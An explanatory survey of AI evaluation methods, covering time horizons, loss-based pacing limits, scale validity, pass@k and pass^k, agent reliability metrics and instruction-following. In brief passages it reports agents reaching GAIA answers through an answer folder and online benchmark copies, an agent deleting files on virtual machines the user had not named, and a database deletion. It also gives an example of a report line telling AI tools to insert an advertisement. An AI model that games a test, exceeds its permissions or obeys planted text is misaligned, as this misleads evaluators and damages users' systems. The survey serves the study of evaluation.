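The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate, so a horizon without a success rate is incomplete. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80%. To find the horizon at any other rate p, solve the formula for t:

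t_p = h / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and assume a slope of 0.6 per doubling. For 80%, ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. Sixteen hours halved 2.31 times is about 3.2 hours. The other rates follow in the same way:

| Success rate | Doublings below 16 hours | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 2.3 | 3.2 hours |
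| 90% | 3.7 | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 99% | 7.7 | 4.8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 11.5 | 20 seconds |

The slope is realistic. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of about 0.56.

The last two rows of the table are extrapolations, though, and are not a sound basis for planning. Separating a 97% success rate from 99% takes a great many attempts, because an agent whose true rate is 97% has about a one-in-five chance of failing at most once in a hundred attempts. METR gives further reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. If the scoring program is wrong on one task in a hundred, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

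The shape of the curve is also doubtful at that end. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. The 4.8 minutes in the table falls within this range, where a tiny difference in success rate corresponds to a large difference in task length. The true 99% horizon of such an agent could be several times longer, or the agent might not reach 99% at any length. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow along a similar trend to the others, but a similar growth trend would not determine how long those horizons are.

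Even the 50% horizon is easy to misread. It measures the difficulty of a task, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which third a job belonged to would know far more than the horizon could tell them. (The chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, written pass^k, is a separate measurement.)

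### Longer horizons and weaker measurements

The choice of tasks raises the same problem as the weighting of environments. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, fixed some and dropped others. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The new figures were mostly within the old margins of error, but METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean it is now measuring the trend in something slightly different.

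The scale is weakest for long tasks. The enlarged collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. By March 2026, the best models could also do all but a few of the tasks in the collection. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

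The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who failed would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be off if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

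METR published its next results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

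The new collection includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did badly on some of these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

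The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and METR's experience over the year shows why. Once models can do nearly every task in the collection, their scores cluster near the top and the margins of error grow much wider. Adding longer tasks helps, but timing a person on a week-long task takes a week of an expert's work per attempt, and some attempts will fail. The work that models still do badly often can't be checked automatically. For example, a person has to judge whether a proposed evaluation is useful, and such judgements are slow, few and open to dispute.

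A model with a week-long horizon on checkable software tasks can still fail at much shorter work that requires judgement. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success. Horizons extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch index were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These extrapolations are not METR's measurements, and the companies' figures describe much messier work. METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. Naam's comparison is good evidence against applying the horizon to a whole job, but much weaker evidence that the horizon is wrong for the tasks it covers.

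### How well a model predicts text

Tests wear out as models improve, so there is some attraction in a measure with no pass mark. Pretraining, as described earlier, teaches a model to predict the next token. Its loss is the average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token_i | the tokens before it)

If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss L would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Researchers often quote perplexity, exp(L), which in this case is 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. They measure the loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, so that memorisation does not artificially lower it.

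In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on held-out text from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about seven times as fast after that. Pachocki suggested using loss to slow the field down. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

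Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says a limit based on loss would miss whatever reinforcement learning adds later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists the figures Kaplan uses to show this. The index, AECI, appears to be Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

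| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Lorica (2026) compares the same two models in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is even harder to fit on a single scale, because it predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Both measures may be accurate, since loss describes the model as it comes out of pretraining and the index describes the finished product that people use.

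oaoage reports two other objections from Kaplan. First, a developer can shift the loss by changing the mix of training material or the format of the test text. Second, a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be a more dangerous way to make progress. Companies also can't compare their losses directly, because each uses its own code as the test text, but they can compare the slopes.

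Pachocki had anticipated much of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that he named himself, including the problem of comparing companies and the neglect of advances outside pretraining. They add an example of gaming in which a model is trained never to produce the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but the first Z in the test text would have a probability of zero and make the loss infinite. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

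Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, because a limit that lets some progress through still slows it more than no limit does. They also think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, and if so, the limit would let a lot of progress through. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Neither he nor Pachocki would rely on loss alone, so they differ mainly over how much weight to give it.

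### Whether the steps are equal

Lewis argues that no existing measure supports reading "seven times as fast" or "22 points apart" as an amount of capability. Statements about amounts need an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same increase, as each extra degree Celsius does for temperature. School tests don't provide one. If Ann scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics and Bob scores 4, Ann is probably better, but nobody would conclude that she is 50% better.

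How large a gain in time horizon looks depends on the scale. METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The gain in hours between these two models, released less than three months apart, is larger than all the progress from the first language models to Opus 4.5. The same gain is a little over one doubling, compared with six and a half doublings between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The measurements give no reason to prefer either way of counting. Fithian's result suggests that even doublings are not equally difficult, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

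The Epoch index takes its units from a statistical model, but they still depend on the logistic curve that Epoch assumed at the start. A rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as one from 73% to 88% only because of that curve, and other S-shaped curves can fit the data as well. Lewis regards this as a fairly minor problem, since changing the curve would not much alter the overall picture.

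A larger problem is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If capability were levelling off while new benchmarks picked out ever finer differences, the index might still climb steadily. Researchers can use the statistical model to tell this apart from real progress only if they assume that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. Epoch describes the 2024 acceleration in its index as consistent with a similar one in METR's horizons, whereas Lewis warns that both could come from a shared artefact. He shows only that this is possible, and the arrival of reasoning models at about that time is an obvious alternative explanation.

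Indices can be defended as rankings, because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change a ranking as long as the order is preserved. Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between models' scores on the Epoch index and their ranks. But rankings can't measure how fast capability improves. A company that released a hundred small upgrades instead of one big one would add a hundred ranks without making any more progress.

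Some arguments only require ranking models by capability. To apply a limit like Pachocki's, a developer has to know whether the next model exceeds it, but not whether the steps on the scale below it are equal. A more serious problem for such a limit is that the ranking can depend on the measure, as it does for GPT-4.5 and o3. Forecasts that capability will keep accelerating also require a scale with equal steps, and they are the most vulnerable to Lewis's criticism.

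Chess ratings largely avoid this problem because they translate into the odds that one player will beat another, and being good at chess more or less means being likely to win. Most of what people want from AI systems doesn't involve beating an opponent, and outperforming another model 999 times in 1,000 on a coding test would not make a model a thousand times better at programming.

### Profiles of ability

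If no single number is enough, an evaluator can report several. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, explain the advantage with the example of a high jumper. A benchmark average is like knowing that the jumper has cleared 85% of their jumps, which is not much help without the heights of the bars. If you know instead that they can clear two metres, you can predict that they will fail at three.

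To find the heights of the bars, Prunty and colleagues list 18 abilities in four families: memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills. Each ability has a rubric for rating how much of it a test question demands, from 0 for none to 5 for a level that only a small minority of people would reach. A language model applies the rubrics to thousands of existing benchmark questions, and the evaluator then estimates the highest level of demand each AI system can handle. Using a language model to grade questions meant for language models looks circular, but they answer that human experts wrote the standards and that earlier work found good agreement between such graders and human experts.

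They profiled six AI systems and found that results varied more between abilities than between model families, which is a reason to doubt that a single number describes any of the systems well. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much each ability matters in their work, so that employers could match systems to jobs. In arguing for profiles, they say that a weaker system whose failures follow a pattern can be more useful than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people can plan around the pattern.

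Jo and Wilson describe a similar, older method from educational testing. A cognitive diagnostic model records which skills a test-taker has mastered and which skills each question requires. For example, the question "3 + 4 − 1" requires addition and subtraction. Someone with both skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and someone who lacks at least one of them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. The method is only as good as its list of skills, which for language models usually comes from human psychology.

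Lewis's objection also applies to profiles, because it holds for each ability separately. The six levels are in order, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5, and a 4 in working memory does not represent the same amount of ability as a 4 in understanding other minds. Matching profiles to jobs has a further limit, because the employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the job requires. A system can therefore match a job well overall and still fall short on an essential ability. For this reason, Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which systems to trial.

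## Measuring whether a system succeeds every time

Evaluators repeat each task because a single run can't show whether the system would succeed at it again. They summarise the results with pass@k or pass^k, two statistics whose names are easy to confuse.

### At least once, or every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Suppose an agent has a probability p of succeeding at a task and its attempts are independent. The probability that all of them succeed is p multiplied by itself k times:

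pass^k = p^k

For pass@k it is easier to start with failure. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case there is at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An evaluator works these out for each task and then averages over the tasks.

Suppose two agents both succeed 75% of the time on a set of 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 75 tasks and always fails the other 25, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 75%. The erratic agent has a 75% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so its pass@4 is 1 − 0.25^4, or 99.6%, and its pass^4 is 0.75^4, or 31.6%. A benchmark that ran each task once would give the two agents about the same score.

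Any other agent with a 75% average falls somewhere between these two, so the average alone isn't enough to calculate pass^k. Raising the average to the power k gives the lowest possible value, which can be far below the true one. METR found that GPT-5 always solved roughly a third of tasks, always failed roughly a third and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved the last group half the time, its average would be about 50%, and 0.5^4 would suggest a pass^4 of about 6%. The true figure would be about 35%, nearly all of it from the tasks that GPT-5 always solved.

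Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. The usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Suppose five out of six runs succeed. There are 15 ways to choose four runs from six, and five of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is one third, compared with 1 if all six runs had succeeded.

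The owner of the steady agent can use one round of testing to find the 25 tasks it fails, then give those tasks to a person. If those tasks have something in common, such as involving a spreadsheet, the owner can also guess which new tasks will fail. The owner of the erratic agent has to check every result, because the agent may fail today at a task it completed yesterday. Rabanser and colleagues make the same comparison and add that a fixed set of failures is much easier to debug.

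The erratic agent is more useful, though, if its work is easy to check and failures do no harm. A programmer with a good automatic test can rerun the agent until the test passes, and will have a working answer within four tries 99.6% of the time. The steady agent would stay at 75% however often the programmer ran it. The erratic agent loses this advantage when a failed attempt does damage, since rerunning it doesn't undo a wrong refund or a deleted database.

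### Four parts of reliability

Neither statistic shows what happens when conditions change, or how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how aviation, nuclear power and the car industry define reliability, and divided it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They score each from 0 to 1.

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when someone repeats a task under the same conditions. The main measure is outcome consistency. If p̂ is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed, the task scores

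(2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task on which every run has the same result scores 1, and an even split scores 0. Two further measures cover how the agent works. One compares the types of action it takes in different runs and the order in which it takes them. The other compares what the runs cost, since an agent that uses 1,000 tokens one day and 50,000 the next for the same request is hard to budget for. The overall consistency score gives outcomes, actions and costs equal weight.

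The formula for outcome consistency corrects an earlier one. In the version of February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues divided the variance of an agent's results by p̂(1 − p̂), which they took to be the largest variance possible at a success rate of p̂, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But they used the sample variance, which divides by K − 1 instead of K, where K is the number of runs. For pass-or-fail results, the sample variance is always K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂). With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results. Subtracting it from 1 gave −0.25, which the program rounded up to 0. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the results page for the study, credits four readers with spotting the mistake independently.

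| Successes in five runs | Score in February | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The February score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. That share is meaningful, but the score gave an agent that failed one of a task's five runs no more credit than one that succeeded in about half of them.

The corrected score overrates agents when there are few runs. An agent that tossed a fair coin on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, because five tosses often come out lopsided. Rabanser's team chose the new formula to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate how the agent would behave in general, but a customer is mainly interested in future runs.

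An agent can also score high on consistency by failing, and one that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. On Princeton University's leaderboard, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under the changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, and cap the result at 1:

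robustness = min(accuracy after the change / ordinary accuracy, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The measure covers three kinds of change: technical faults, such as a tool that doesn't respond; harmless changes to the agent's environment, such as a new date format; and rewordings of the request, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Predictability is whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. After each task the agent states its confidence c, between 0 and 1, and the outcome y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score is

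predictability = 1 − the average of (c − y)²

An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. Calibration and discrimination both contribute to a good score. Calibration means that the agent's confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence, for example. Discrimination means that it is more confident about its successes than about its failures. An agent that succeeds on 75% of tasks and always states 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate, so its stated confidence doesn't help in deciding which results to check.

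The predictability score is not quite independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so its score rises as it gets better at the tasks, even if it learns nothing about its own limits. Discrimination, which they also report separately, is less open to this objection.

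Safety, in the narrow sense that Rabanser and colleagues give the word, combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of the violations

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. The safety formula has a milder form of the same problem. It counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so an agent that commits one high-severity violation in a hundred tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits four low-severity ones. Because severity is capped at 1, even wiping out a company's records counts no more than four low-severity violations. Rabanser and colleagues partly address this by publishing the number of violations at each level of severity, and they recommend treating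 any decline in safety as a reason not to deploy an agent.

### Two years of models

The February version of the study covered 14 models. The final version, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The study tested the models as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the study used only the remaining 26.

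Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero for models that allow users to set it. They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every task, injected technical faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the tools and data. They used another language model to check for broken rules. Agents in real use often run at higher temperatures, so the study may overstate their consistency.

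For the final version, the team also blocked several ways agents could get the GAIA answers. These included a folder that contained the correct answer and online copies of the benchmark, which agents had in many cases gone straight to. An agent that looks up the answer every time would be very consistent, but measuring that consistency would not show how reliably it does the work.

In both versions, the main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over the two years while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

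Some parts of reliability did improve. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, and they break the rules of τ-bench much less often, though wrong charges and refunds are still their most common violation. Reasoning models are generally more reliable than others. Nearly all models cope well with technical faults and changed formats, but some still do markedly worse when someone rewords the request. Rabanser and colleagues find this surprising. One possible reason is that a broken tool usually produces an error message the agent can react to, whereas the agent gets no warning when it misunderstands an unfamiliar wording.

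Outcome consistency and discrimination improved much less. Agents tend to take the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. The most accurate agent on Princeton's leaderboard succeeds on 80% of tasks, but its stated confidence is almost no use for identifying the 20% it fails. It scores 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5.

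That number is better evidence than the comparison of trends. Saying that reliability "lags" accuracy means comparing slopes on two scales with different units, and Lewis's warning about unequal steps applies to both scales. Overall reliability on the leaderboard ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of that score and is between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, even the very weak ones, so it had little room to rise.

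A more basic objection is that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately, since an agent that never fails is automatically consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, that evaluators keep devising harder tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. For instance, a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time.

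### Easy questions, sixteen times over

If greater capability made models more reliable, the strongest models should at least be reliable on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this for Google in *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November 2026. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of one simple question and three close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The models have no tools and answer in a single turn.

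On the strict score, family pass^4, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The lenient score, family pass@4, requires success only once across repeated attempts. The five best of the 18 models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try and reached 100% on the lenient score, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. The gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst.

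In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. The strict scores for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were 80.5% and 73.7%, and the weakest model's was 18.6%.

If Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of answering each question correctly, it would pass only 0.978^16, or about 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in the roughly ten families, out of 136, that it failed. In this respect it is much closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. Within those families it was still right about 70% of the time, so a user who tried one of those questions once would probably see it succeed.

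The exam's designers did not intend it to be a representative sample of easy questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The scores therefore overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. The selection may also have affected the ranking a little, because four of the five earlier models came from Google and Anthropic and one came from OpenAI. If new models share the weaknesses of the same company's older ones, the questions were somewhat harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's.

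The comparison with people is also less clear than the exam's name suggests. According to Faisal, at least three out of four human raters answered each starting question correctly, but the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models. Nobody seems to have tested whether a person can give 16 correct answers in a row. If human errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would do so on about one family of questions in five. Human errors probably cluster too, so the true figure would be higher, but there is no evidence here that people would pass the strict test.

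Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common are misjudging positions, directions or paths (31% of all errors) and miscounting objects (23%). Part of the reason is that 316 of the 544 prompts contain an image, but prompts with images also produced about twice as many errors each as prompts without them. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less on visual questions than on text, presumably because reasoning can't do much once the model has misread the picture. The remaining gap for the best models is therefore largely a weakness in vision, and there is less reason to think that they are erratic at everything.

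### Errors that add up

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that a model that is right 96–98% of the time could still fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k, with steps in place of repeated attempts. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. When p is 99%, the chance of completing 70 steps without an error is about one half.

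Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how long a task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% overall success | Steps at 99% overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from this formula, which people often cite to show that agents can't do long tasks. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. The length of task that agents complete can therefore grow rapidly even when progress on short tests seems to be slowing down.

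The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the agent never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration.

They tested the first assumption on a task with only easy steps. A model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached. In every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. It needs no plan and no outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got through fifteen turns without an error less than half the time. A model with constant accuracy would produce that result if it got about 95% of steps right. Since Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, its accuracy must have fallen over the run.

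To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text was part of the problem. Errors in the history reduced accuracy further. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness. Models that reason before answering did not, and they could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps, and the next best model completed 432.

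When errors lead to further errors, multiplying an average per-step success rate can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Suppose 1% of an agent's steps are wrong, but the errors come in runs of ten. A new run then starts only about once in 1,000 steps, so 93% of 70-step tasks finish without an error. Multiplying the average success rate of 99% over 70 steps would predict only about half. An evaluator who includes the steps after a first error in the average, and then multiplies it, will underestimate how often the agent completes a task without error.

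*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to applying the formula to each token, because a model can look back over everything it has written and most tokens depend little on distant text. It also points out that taking the most common of several answers often improves accuracy, and argues that this would not happen if errors built up uniformly. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that is right in only 30% of its attempts will still give the right answer more often than any other if its wrong answers are all different.

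The result depends most on whether the agent corrects its errors. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage. The agent then has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, compared with 69 if it repaired none of its errors. A coding agent that runs tests as it works can often find and repair its errors, but not when the error is an action with immediate effects, such as the deletion of Lemkin's database.

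*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, reports mixed evidence on whether models can correct themselves without outside feedback. One widely cited finding is that models don't reliably become more accurate by reviewing their own reasoning, and sometimes become less accurate. In a comparison of three models, GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model was right 94% of the time but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, probably because they were harder to spot. After correction, about 5% of the strongest model's answers were still wrong, compared with about 25% for GPT-3.5.

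Failures in longer tasks might also show whether agents become more or less error-prone as they work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that METR's results fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its 99% time horizon would be about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. Ord has since withdrawn the suggestion. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that the risk probably isn't constant, and that it declines as a task goes on. The risk would be likely to decline if agents corrected their errors or did the hardest part first.

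But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* explains that a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of 16 hours, and that the risk of failure stays constant within each task. Then 27% of all runs fail in the first hour. Of the runs that survive four hours, only about 7% fail in the fifth, because most runs on the tasks with the shorter half-life have already failed. METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths, so it can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as they work or whether the remaining tasks had a lower risk from the start. Repeating the same tasks and recording where each run goes wrong would be a better test.

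## What counts as following an instruction

To measure how often a system follows instructions, evaluators must first decide what counts as following one. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to cut a report to 500 words. The agent satisfies the literal wording if the result has 500 words, but it does what the manager meant only if the main findings are still there. If the report contains a stray line telling AI tools to insert an advertisement, the agent also has to obey the manager rather than that line. And if the manager asked on Monday for British spelling in everything, the agent should still be using it on Friday. An agent can meet any one of these criteria and fail the others, so a score for "instruction-following" means little without knowing which of them the test measured.

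### Words and intentions

In *What is the alignment problem?*, Leike divides what people want from a language model into explicit and implicit intentions. An explicit intention is one a user could state in an instruction, such as wanting a summary of a text. Implicit intentions usually go unstated, such as not wanting the summary to be abusive or contain invented facts. There are too many of them to list in a prompt, so a system that did only what the words required would often disappoint its users.

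A system that guesses too freely at what its user wants also causes trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been doing this when it removed files from virtual machines the user had not named. If it had read the request more literally, it would have left those files alone.

OpenAI tries to exclude both mistakes in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It revised the document on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The revised Spec starts from "faithfulness to human intent", which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes as understanding what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

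*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI also objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can mention that the user might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

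This complicates testing, because the right response is sometimes to check with the user before complying or refusing. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants the model to check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. An evaluator who records only whether the email went out would mark a sensible question as a failure. But if the evaluator always gives full marks for asking, a model that questions every request will get a perfect score even if people find it frustrating to use.

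### Whose instruction it is

Models receive instructions from several parties at once. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI settles conflicts with a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October revision, explains that every rule and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should prioritise the letter and spirit of whichever has higher authority.

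Neither users nor developers can override a hard rule, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. But if a user asks the model to make fun of them, that request generally overrides the default rule against abuse. A hint is enough to change some defaults, such as the model's tone, while its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity change only with an explicit instruction.

Mowshowitz finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the new version. The exception is the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which has moved from the top level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. This may make little practical difference, since users could already permit a good deal, but it changes which behaviour counts as disobedience.

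A refusal can count as following instructions. If a developer has limited an assistant to cooking, the assistant obeys the developer when it declines a question about tax. The user may well count the same refusal as a failure to follow instructions, so a test has to specify whose instructions the assistant is being scored on.

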